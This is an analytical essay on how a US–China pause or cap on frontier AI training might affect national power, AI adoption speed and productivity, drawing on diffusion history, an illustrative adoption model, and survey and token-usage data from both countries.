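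Anthropic wants the United States to negotiate on AI safety with a large lead in capability, because it thinks talks have the best prospects then. But a larger lead would also make a freeze less attractive to China, so American negotiators would have to apply more pressure or offer larger concessions to get one. A cap on capability would avoid much of this problem, since it would let China catch up.

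### From a better model to national power

In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI and education, criticises Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would let China dominate democracies militarily. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and that it needs competitive drones and cyber defences, but says Amodei never explains how a small advantage in models becomes military domination.

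Bauschard sees no reason why one country should lead in mathematics benchmarks, cyber offence, robotics and the use of AI in factories all at once. He asks what a particular lead would let one side do to the other. A slightly higher place on a leaderboard would not be a serious advantage, but a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter would be. He also asks whether the capability works outside tests, whether the country can deploy it at scale, and whether the lead will last beyond the next release.

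A halt changes the answer to his question about how long a lead lasts. In open competition, a rival's next model may wipe out a small lead within months, but during a halt there is no next model, so even a marginal lead could last for years. The halt would make that lead more valuable if it included one militarily important ability that the other country lacked.

Most of his other objections become stronger. He points out that AI-driven drones require minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers, supply chains and organised military units. All of these could keep growing during a halt while the models stayed the same, so they would account for more of any change in the balance. Amodei's Marines would also need factories to make their weapons. The geniuses he imagines could design better drones and production lines, but Amodei acknowledges that how quickly the physical world responds may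 limit what they achieve. China's large manufacturing base would help it build what its own somewhat weaker models designed.

Whether the leading model outweighs more factories and wider use therefore depends on how much better it is. A lead of several years over a rival without powerful AI might be enough. A lead of a few months between models that both fall short of Amodei's definition probably would not be, unless it covered an ability such as finding and exploiting software flaws, where a small team can act quickly and needs little new hardware.

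Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the case for staying ahead. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes the same systems will obey whichever government owns them. If they don't, a lead might endanger the country that holds it. Amodei could answer that pacing is meant to give companies time to make their models controllable, but that wouldn't settle whether a government should count on obedience when it plans for war.

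The race could also cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. FP Analytics warned in a 2025 report, cited by Bauschard, that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. A mutual halt would remove much of the pressure to act early, but only if China's leaders believed that American laboratories had stopped improving their private models too.

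## Whether a pause would speed adoption, and how soon it would matter

People who argue that China would gain from a training pause and people who argue that the US would gain both expect it to shift attention to using existing models. Attention could shift without adoption speeding up, but some people expect a pause to speed up adoption too. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the slogan "slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

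There has never been a mutual pause to test this on. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that companies haven't agreed on what pacing means. They suggest it could be defined by how a company divides its resources between running current models and developing new ones. Such a rule would, by design, shift resources towards serving customers. But Singer leaves open what companies and governments would do with the extra time.

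### Product work on an unchanged model

A laboratory that could not train a successor to its current model would have spare engineers, money and compute, and the obvious use for them is improving products. The best evidence that product work increases adoption comes from coding agents. Heavy use of agents took off with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in late November 2025. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, attributes this mostly to changes in the model's harness, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and manages its work. He argues that models have improved so quickly that a "capability overhang" has built up, and that slower progress would help laboratories reduce it.

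If Thompson is right about the harness, AI could become much more useful during a halt, but the benefit might not stay in the country that did the work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Thompson that his company uses one harness for its own models, OpenAI's, Anthropic's and any open-weight model. Such a harness would also improve a free Chinese model, so American product work could narrow the practical gap between the two countries' models.

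The laboratories also began moving into products without a pause. OpenAI was already forming a company to deploy AI in May 2026, and Thompson (2026) noted that the other laboratories were not far behind. A pause would add to this shift, but perhaps not by much, because frontier researchers are few and most of the remaining work has to be done within individual businesses. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer of the IT services company Cognizant, says in Rediff's *AI Enablement Requires Engineering* (2025) that AI needs customising for each business and that "you can't just sprinkle your organisation with co-pilots and be done with it". Cognizant sells such customising, but his point fits Ding's theory. Moving a thousand researchers from training to products would give firms better general tools, but it would not supply the average engineers who adapt them.

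### Are buyers waiting for the next model?

A firm that expects a much better model in six months has a reason to put off buying. Suppose it costs $100,000 to build an AI system that handles invoices. If a new model makes the system obsolete after a year, the system has to save the firm more than $100,000 by then to be worth building. If it lasts four years, savings of just over $25,000 a year are enough, ignoring interest. A stable model would therefore make many smaller projects worth doing, and such projects make up a large part of AI's diffusion.

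This argument is weaker where firms can replace the model and keep the rest of the system, as Microsoft does. Each new model improves their software with little rework, and a pause would stop those improvements. Buyers in general also show little sign of holding back. Even as new models kept arriving in 2026, demand for agents was strong enough that Thompson thinks the world needs all the compute companies are building.

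A pause with a known end date could lead firms to put off adoption again. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports Anthropic's warning that laboratories under a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better ways to train. Customers who expected a large jump in capability when training resumed would have good reason to delay big projects during the last few months of the pause. Those months would be a large part of a one-year pause. An open-ended pause would avoid this problem only if firms believed it would last.

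### Cheaper models or stronger incumbents

During a pause, developers would have to rely on their existing models for income. *Up the Stack*, an article in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that competition will probably push the price of inference towards the cost of running the model, partly because leading models differ little and customers can switch easily. A pause would increase the pressure on developers, because none of them could escape the competition by training a better model. Lower prices would help adoption. Developers would also have a stronger reason to move into finished products, which would help adoption at first but could leave business customers dependent on one supplier.

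Some commentators think commercial motives already partly explain the interest in slowing down. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch. Thompson believes the laboratories' concern about safety is sincere but thinks a slowdown would also suit them commercially.

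Critics fear that a slowdown would reduce competition and could consolidate the power of the frontier laboratories just as many others are trying to catch up, according to *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026). This worry applies most to a strict halt, under which no new company could train a rival model. A cap would let followers reach the leaders and should keep prices down. Even under a halt, anyone could run existing open-weight Chinese models, which would limit what American companies could charge for routine work. American companies would have more freedom to raise prices for the hardest tasks, where those models are weakest.

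### What could slow adoption down

The most direct way a pause could slow adoption is by reducing investment. Investors have funded data centres partly because they expect better models, and the same data centres run the models that firms use now. Hodjat thinks there is a bubble in building large language models but expects business adoption to continue unaffected even if it bursts within two years. That is plausible for firms that already save money with AI, but less so for growth in use, which needs more chips.

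Equipment already in place would soften the initial effect of any fall in investment. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) points out that the World Wide Web spread quickly because homes and offices already had computers, many of them connected to modems or networks. Chips that companies bought for training would likewise still be available during a pause. If investors stopped paying for new chips, a shortage would follow some years later. It might be worse in the United States, where AI companies rely heavily on private investors. China's AI Plus programme pays for some adoption directly, and its funding depends less on hopes for the next model.

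A pause would also weaken one of the main attractions for new users, AI's growing range of abilities, though how much depends on what the agreement forbids. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards success. A limit on pretraining alone would leave room for more such gains, but the halt drafted by Scher and colleagues would not, because it also sets a low ceiling on further training of existing models.

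Safety rules could restrict use directly. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) reports that by August 2026 the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had both held models back. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both the commercial release and the internal use of models that present an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports such a power but expects contested judgement calls. These proposals mainly concern new models, and a careful government could apply them without restricting the models that firms already use.

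The effect on adoption would depend a good deal on the reason for the pause. Customers might carry on as before if governments agreed to it as a precaution. But if governments were responding to damage by AI agents to a power grid or a banking system, hospitals and banks would probably switch off some of their agents, and regulators would look at use as closely as training. Singer expects that Beijing's opposition to slowing down may soften if Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. China might then restrict use at home as well.

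But rules can also speed adoption. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard* (2025) borrows the economist Douglass North's distinction between institutions, which are the rules and incentives, and organisations, which are the actors that work within them. A hospital that is able to install a diagnostic model may still wait until it knows who is liable for a mistake. Legislators could use a pause to settle such questions while the technology isn't changing, but they could also leave them unsettled, as they often have in the past when technology was advancing.

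A pause would probably speed adoption somewhat among firms that need better products and lower prices, but do little for firms that lack trained people or clear rules. A pause that followed a disaster, or that caused investment to collapse, could easily slow adoption.

### How long electricity and computers took

In 1990 the Stanford economic historian Paul David published "The Dynamo and the Computer", which used the history of electricity to explain why computers had not yet done much for productivity. As the history site HNN recounts his argument, light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient.

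Around 1900, steam engines still provided around 80% of the power capacity for driving machinery in American factories (Devine 1983). By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used an electric motor, electric motors provided about 78%. Devine considers this perhaps the fastest and most complete change in energy use on record.

The gains in output from electrification came late, but then they came quickly. *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a "productivity pause" of some three decades, when American manufacturing output grew by less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used. From 1919 the rate was more than 5%. Seven years at the faster rate add more than thirty at the slower one. Anyone comparing two countries' productivity after ten or even twenty years of electrification would have missed most of its eventual effect.

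Economists have also measured lags for many technologies at once. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Records of first use are patchy, so they inferred when each technology arrived from the shape of its later growth, which is steep at first and then flattens. This gave plausible and precise estimates for 836 of 1,278 country-technology pairs. The average lag between invention and adoption was 47 years, and the median was 35. The version published as Comin and Hobijn (2010) put the average at 45 years. Comin and Mestieri (2022), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, found 41 years for 31 technologies.

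These numbers measure how long a country took to start using a technology that already existed elsewhere, so they don't apply directly to the United States and China, which have both started using AI. The contest between them is about how intensively each uses it, which Comin and Mestieri estimate separately. Differences in intensity can be large and lasting. In the World Intellectual Property Organization's paper, developing economies use a technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones on average.

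The lags have also shrunk. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries in Comin and Hobijn's sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster than one invented a decade earlier. This trend had held for 200 years, but Comin and Hobijn point out that it can't go on forever. At that rate, a technology invented 35 years after one with a 15-year lag would have no lag at all. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, similarly found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

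Comin and Hobijn attribute 54% of the variation in adoption lags to differences between technologies and only 18% to differences between countries. Even so, they estimate that lags account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person, which gives Ding's argument some support. Comin and colleagues also found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so a country's ability to spread technology seems fairly general.

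### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm costs money before it earns any. Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* explains that a new technology can seem to hurt productivity at first, because the learning and investment it requires do not yet raise output. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it climbs.

Suppose a firm has 100 equally productive employees and takes ten of them off their normal jobs for two years to redesign procedures around AI. Output falls by 10% while the number of staff stays the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. The ten have produced valuable new procedures and trained their colleagues, but national statisticians mostly don't count this as output. When the ten return to their jobs and output rises to 20% above its original level, measured productivity jumps. Statisticians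 then overstate the improvement, because part of the extra output comes from an asset they never counted.

The same thing can happen to a whole country. If all firms were the same size, and 30% of them were reorganising in this way in one country and 10% in another, measured productivity would fall by 3% in the first and 1% in the second. During the first years of a pause, the country adopting AI more thoroughly could therefore appear to be doing worse. A government that watched only the productivity figures might conclude that the agreement was hurting it and leave just before the gains arrived.

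### Can AI spread faster than institutions change?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow diffusion in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products that companies build with those methods, people's decisions to use the products, and the changes that organisations and laws make in response. New methods may appear every few months, but organisations and laws adjust more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this adjustment to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

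If they are right, a pause would neither speed nor slow adoption much, because a shortage of good models is not what holds most firms back. A pause would still give institutions time to catch up with the models, which might help them use AI better, even if they adopted it no sooner.

Good evidence from 2026 shows that parts of this process are faster than they used to be. More than two-fifths of China's population had used generative AI by the end of 2025, most of them for less than a year. Agents became a major source of demand for computing within months of Opus 4.5's release. As with the web, people can reach AI through phones, computers and cloud services they already have, whereas a factory adopting electricity in 1900 had to buy motors and wait for a power station. Agents may also help install themselves.

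Most of this evidence is about people and firms starting to use AI, while the argument for slow diffusion is about what they change afterwards. Electric light also reached many buildings long before factories reorganised around electric motors. OpenAI's decision to form a deployment company fits the slower view, and Thompson took it as evidence that AI will need to be implemented from the top down to have an impact. AI will most likely spread to users in a few years. Reorganisation will most likely take longer, though probably less time than it took with electricity, because much of that delay came from building physical equipment that AI doesn't need.

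### A better model or faster adoption

An invented example shows how a frozen gap in models interacts with a difference in the speed of adoption. Let the value a country gets from AI be the quality of its models, *q*, times the share of people who use them, *u*:

*V*(*t*) = *q* × *u*(*t*).

Use grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. One way to describe this is to let the odds of use, *u*/(1 − *u*), grow at a steady continuous rate *k*. Starting from *u*₀, use after *t* years is then

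*u*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *u*₀)/*u*₀) e^(−*kt*)).

Country A's models have a quality of 1.0, and 25% of its people use them. Its *k* is 0.4, so the odds of use rise by about half each year. Country B's models have a quality of 0.8, and 20% of its people use them. Its *k* is 0.7, so the odds roughly double each year. Quality stays constant in both countries because training has stopped. In the table, 100 means everyone uses models of quality 1.0.

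| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's value | 25 | 33 | 43 | 53 | 62 | 71 | 79 |
| B's value | 16 | 27 | 40 | 54 | 64 | 71 | 75 |

B overtakes A after about 2.6 years and falls behind again after about 5.1. Its lead is never more than about two points, and over the full six years A still gets nearly 4% more value. B loses its lead because its value can't rise above 80, even if everyone uses its models.

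Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change to the example | When B leads |
|---|---|
| None | From year 2.6 to year 5.1 |
| B's quality is 0.7 | Never |
| B's quality is 0.9 | From year 1.5 to year 7.9 |
| B's quality is 1.0, as a cap might allow | From year 1.0 onwards |
| B's *k* is 0.6 | Never |
| A's *k* is 0.5 | Never |
| Both countries' *k* is a quarter higher | From year 2.1 to year 4.1 |
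| A's use levels off at 75% | From year 1.9 onwards |

Nobody knows the real values nearly well enough to choose between these rows. A small change in the assumed speed of adoption removes B's lead altogether, and a modest improvement in B's models makes the lead last about two and a half times as long.

If a pause sped up adoption equally in both countries, the same events would happen in the same order, but sooner. Whether a pause would speed adoption therefore matters less for the US–China balance than whether it would help one country more than the other. Better harnesses that work with any model, for example, would help both. A collapse in private investment would probably hurt the United States more, and a freeze on chip sales would hurt China more.

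The example leaves out a lot. Comin and colleagues found that technologies do not follow this S-shaped curve when adoption is measured by how intensively people use them, which is what productivity depends on. Value may also fall faster than quality on long tasks, where a slightly weaker model fails much more often. That would worsen B's position in demanding work but barely change it in simple work.

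### Six weeks, one year and ten years

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is the closest thing to a test of a short pause. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's modelling suggests that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. One reader of the post wondered whether Anthropic might simply use the time for post-training. Six weeks is very little time for adoption, since many large firms take longer than that to approve a purchase. In the invented example, even a pause that raised both countries' *k* by a quarter would add only two or three tenths of a point to each country's value in six weeks.

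A longer-running rule can do more than a short pause. Lifland estimates that making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model in AI research would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Firms would welcome the extra time, but they would still need more to reorganise.

A year would be long enough for laboratories to improve their products noticeably and for customers to start using them. In the example, a pause that raised *k* by a quarter would add about two points to A's value after a year and three to B's, and A would still be ahead. Little of this would show up in national output, and the J-curve could make the faster adopter look slower. Buyers would also start waiting again as the end of the pause approached. A one-year pause would probably affect the balance mainly through its terms, such as whether China could buy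 more chips, and through where each country's models stood when training resumed.

In a ten-year pause, firms could redesign their work, universities could train a generation of engineers, and lawmakers could settle most questions of liability. Countries can also become better at adoption in that time, or at least over a few decades. Comin and Hobijn found that Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often took longer than sub-Saharan Africa to adopt technologies from before 1950, but adopted later ones about as fast as rich countries did. China's diffusion deficit and any American advantage may therefore not be permanent. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe requires many years of slowdown, so the pause that safety advocates want would also be long enough for adoption to affect the US–China balance.

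However, a long pause would not automatically favour the faster adopter. After ten years in the original example, nearly everyone in both countries uses AI, and A's value is 95 to B's 80. A's lead comes almost entirely from the frozen difference in models. B stays ahead only if its models catch up or if A's use levels off well below B's. The history of intensity of use suggests that countries do level off at different points. Over a decade, the balance would therefore depend more on how far each country's firms eventually change their work than on how quickly they begin.

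## What surveys and output data show about AI use in the two countries

The best-known figure for China is that more than half of its people have tried generative AI, and the best-known figure for the United States is that a quarter of businesses use AI. These figures don't show that China is ahead, because the first counts people and the second counts businesses. Microsoft, which tries to measure both countries in the same way, puts the United States well ahead.

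### American firms and workers

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions during the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that each round goes to 200,000 businesses out of 1.2 million, so any one business answers at most once every twelve weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% of establishments said yes, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which draws on a Goldman Sachs note of 1 December.

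The trend is harder to measure than the level because the bureau changed its question. Until November 2025, it asked only about using AI to produce goods or services. The Federal Reserve (2026) marks the change as a break in its charts. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% to the new one by the following February. Most of that jump probably came from the wording. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that overall use on the new question was between 17% and 20% from December to May, so the rise to 25.0% looks real.

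Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 25.0% probably reflects that wording. A shop owner who uses a chatbot to write invoices might hesitate to call it superintelligence, which would make the figure slightly too low.

Goldman reports that 28.2% of firms expect to be using AI within six months. This is almost certainly a total, not an addition to the 25.0% already using AI. Actual use is now 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months ago.

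Large firms use AI most. On average over six survey rounds up to early October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 27.9% of those with 50 to 99 and 21.1% of those with five to nine. The rate was slightly higher, at 23.3%, among firms with one to four employees.

Because most firms are small, a count of firms understates how many people work somewhere that uses AI. Suppose nine firms have 10 workers each and one has 110. If only the largest uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but that firm employs 55% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, applies this weighting to survey data. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment. The 32% counts all of a firm's workers even if only its marketing department uses AI, so it isn't the share of workers who used AI themselves.

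Surveys of individuals give higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms with the about 41% of individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. Some of these people presumably use a chatbot on their own initiative, and whoever fills in their employer's Census form may not know about it.

Survey estimates of AI use depend as much on the frequency of use counted as on who is asked. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said in the third quarter that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms actively use AI and that more than two-thirds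 of the executives use it regularly, averaging an hour and a half a week.

### China's 700 million users

The official Chinese figures come from telephone surveys by the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC). According to its 57th report on internet use, *第57次中国互联网络发展状况统计报告* (2026), interviewers call random mobile and home numbers in every mainland province and speak to people aged six and over. CNNIC then weights the answers to match the population. It gives a margin of error of at most 0.64 percentage points, about what a simple random sample of 23,000 people would produce.

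Sampling error is therefore a minor problem. The definition of a user matters more, because it includes anyone who has used a generative AI product in the past six months. By that standard, 17.7% of the population used generative AI in December 2024, 36.5% in June 2025 and 42.8% in December 2025. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026 the share had passed 50%, or more than 700 million people. A fuller account in Chinese, *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (王, 2026), describes this number as an estimate.

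Many of these users are not workers. In December 2025, 30.1% were students, 14.0% were retired or out of work, and 1.3% were factory workers. When asked what they used AI for, 76.0% said answering questions, 32.5% said producing work summaries, minutes or slides, and 10.8% said writing code. Since 42.8% of the population uses AI, about 14% of the population uses it for summaries, minutes or slides, and some of those people must be students preparing presentations.

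CNNIC also found that 13.9% of employed internet users had work "related to" AI, up 3.1 percentage points in six months. This is the closest Chinese counterpart to the American figures of 41% and 53%, but it is only roughly comparable, because a clerk who occasionally asks a chatbot to fix a letter might not say that her job is related to AI.

Use at work seems to be growing quickly. 王 reports that the number of times people used AI office apps more than doubled in a year. The newest breakdown of what people use AI for adds little. The mid-2026 figures for answering questions, images and text in Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026) match December's to the nearest percentage point, so they may repeat the earlier survey.

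Chinese executives and investors say China is ahead in getting AI apps to everyday users. *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Shen, 2026) quotes a manager at Alibaba's cloud business, who credits the country's many entrepreneurs and engineers. He sells AI services, and his reported remarks include no usage data. China must lead in the number of users, though, since it has about twice as many as the United States has people.

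### Which Chinese firms use AI

Evidence on Chinese firms is thinner and harder to reconcile. The research company IDC, whose survey CNNIC cites, found that the share of industrial firms using large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. In the summer of 2026, however, an industry ministry official said AI use had passed 30% among manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (about $3 million). Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026) reports his remarks.

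The ministry's figure is lower than IDC's, although it would be expected to be higher because it is more recent and seems to cover any kind of AI. The most likely explanation is that IDC surveyed larger or more advanced firms. The ministry's figure is the safer guide to Chinese manufacturing, though the ministry is promoting AI in factories and so has an interest in reporting a high number.

Neither number describes Chinese business as a whole. China has about 65 million small and medium-sized firms, and nearly three-quarters of them are micro-enterprises. The ministry's count excludes businesses such as noodle shops, while the Census Bureau's could well include their American equivalents. A fairer comparison for China's 30% is the rate among American firms with at least 20 employees, which ranges from 24% to 41% depending on size. On that basis the two countries look roughly level. But the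 American rates cover all industries, and the Chinese one may include image-recognition systems that factories were using before chatbots existed.

### Counting tokens

Another way to measure use is to count the tokens models read and write. China processed more than 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). A year earlier, the official figure was 30 trillion. Daily token use therefore grew about seventeenfold, while the share of people using generative AI grew by about 40%.

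Most of that growth can't have come from people chatting. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), an AI-written news item about a report from a state research institute, puts June consumption at about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times December's level. December consumption was therefore roughly 125 trillion a day, or about 200,000 tokens for each of the 602 million people then using generative AI. Yet users of the AI companies' own apps spent an average of 143 minutes a month in them, less than five minutes a day, which is far too little time to read 200,000 tokens.

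Software must account for the rest. An agent that is fixing a program rereads the same files at every step, calls other tools and processes what they return. If it starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each of 50 steps, rereading everything each time, it reads

50 × 10,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 1,725,000 tokens

to produce something that a person might read in a few minutes. Developers can reduce the cost of rereading, but it may still appear in the count. A badly designed agent also uses more tokens than a good one for the same job, so a rising total can mean more useful work or more waste.

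The official series also grows at an oddly uneven rate. Jiang (2026), in *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*, gives more than 140 trillion tokens a day for March, only slightly above December's level. The total would then have more than tripled in the three months to June. Use of agents may have risen sharply that spring, or the people compiling the figures may have begun to count more services.

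Rising token prices are some evidence that the demand is real. Average Chinese prices roughly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026, from 6.8 to 13.46 yuan on the research institute's standardised measure. If token use came only from free trials and price wars, it should have fallen as prices rose. The industry ministry also says that 71.4% of China's computing capacity was in use at the end of June, which is hard to reconcile with the older estimate that as many as 80% of data centres were idle.

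Even at the new price, Chinese models cost about a ninth as much as the foreign models in the institute's comparison, which averaged 117.8 yuan. Low prices encourage people to use many tokens on tasks of little value, so a country could lead in token volume even if it trails in what customers are willing to pay for those tokens.

Individual companies' counts are even weaker evidence. Tencent said that its Hunyuan 3 model handled 68 times as many tokens in its first week as Hunyuan 2 had, but this may mainly reflect how few people used Hunyuan 2. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models had led American ones in weekly tokens for 13 straight weeks by late July, according to Xinhua. This ranking groups models by their country of origin, and because OpenRouter's customers are all over the world, it doesn't show where people use them. It also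 leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### One measure for both countries

Microsoft estimated that 26.3% of working-age people in the United States and 15.4% in China used AI, apparently in the first half of 2025, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) puts the American share at 31.3% in the first quarter of 2026, which ranked the country 21st in the world.

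CNNIC put generative AI use at 36.5% of China's whole population in June 2025, more than twice Microsoft's figure for people aged 15 to 64. Different definitions explain some of this gap, but Microsoft's method probably explains more. Microsoft starts with anonymised data from over a billion Windows devices and then adjusts for devices that don't run Windows. Its estimate for China depends mostly on that adjustment, because nearly all Chinese internet users go online by phone and only about a third use a desktop computer. Among Chinese users of generative AI, 86.0% use phone apps and 33.7% use websites.

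Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists other gaps in Microsoft's measure. The measure covers only selected websites and apps, leaves out AI built into other software, and has thin data for parts of China. Leaving out built-in AI affects the figures for both countries, since they exclude an American accountant who uses only the assistant in her spreadsheet or a Chinese shopper who uses only the one in a shopping app.

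Restrictions on American services hide some Chinese use as well. A programmer in Shenzhen has to go through a foreign server or a reseller to use an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The American company may then record a customer in Singapore or not know where the customer is. Any Chinese total that counts only domestic services would also miss this use. People who take that trouble are probably among the heaviest users, so the undercount could be larger for tokens than for number of users.

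| Source | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey, from Lichtenberg | US businesses | Any business function in the past two weeks | Late 2026 | 25.0% |
| Allen | US individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Gallup | US employees | At work, a few times a year or more | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| Gallup | US employees | At work, daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
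| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four rich countries | Firm actively uses AI | Published early 2026 | 69% |
| CNNIC | Whole population of mainland China | Generative AI in the past six months | December 2025 | 42.8% |
| IDC, from CNNIC | Chinese industrial firms | Large models and agents | 2025 | 47.5% |
| Industry ministry, from Xinhua | Chinese manufacturers above 20 million yuan in revenue | AI of any kind, apparently | Summer 2026 | Over 30% |
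| Microsoft, from THE Journal | Working-age people | Selected AI websites and apps | Apparently early 2025 | US 26.3%, China 15.4% |

### Use without much gain, so far

AI use adds to national power in Ding's sense only if it raises output. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, and to reduce employment by 0.7%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

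One would expect gains from AI to appear first in programming, and two studies from 2026 show how those gains can shrink before they reach customers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the share the company later undid did not rise. But the developers had been ordered to produce more changes, and they could easily comply by splitting one change into two.

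Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Either the extra code was worth less or it was waiting for people to review, test and approve it.

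Simple arithmetic explains much of this. If a task takes up a share *s* of all the work and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the total work falls by

*s* × (1 − 1/*k*).

If writing code takes 30% of a software team's time and AI makes it three times as fast, the team saves 20% of its time. Even if AI made coding instant, the team could save no more than 30% unless AI also sped up its other work.

The same arithmetic applies to the gains that Chinese officials report. According to Xinhua, AI makes visual inspection more than six times as efficient as inspection by people and has shortened preclinical drug research by 40%. If inspection is 5% of a factory's work, a sixfold improvement saves about 4% of the total, which is still worthwhile. But these are successes that the government chose to report, while the American evidence includes firms where AI had no effect, so comparing them can't show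 which country gains more from a given amount of use.

Some effects of AI may appear in employment before productivity figures. Goldman finds that, outside manufacturing, American industries that use more AI have had weaker job growth. In June it estimated that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. The correlation is statistically significant, but industries that adopt AI early, such as software, also had other reasons to hire less. The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI varies widely by month. It was 38,579 in May and 1,265 in October.

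### Growth from building and growth from use

AI has lifted economic growth more in the United States than in China, and most of the measurable lift comes from building and equipping data centres. In the American national accounts, investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a rise equal to 2.1% of GDP. Goldman estimates that construction employment related to data centres is 319,000 above trend, up from its June estimate of 212,000. In November, specialist contractors on non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, while total American payrolls fell by 6,000.

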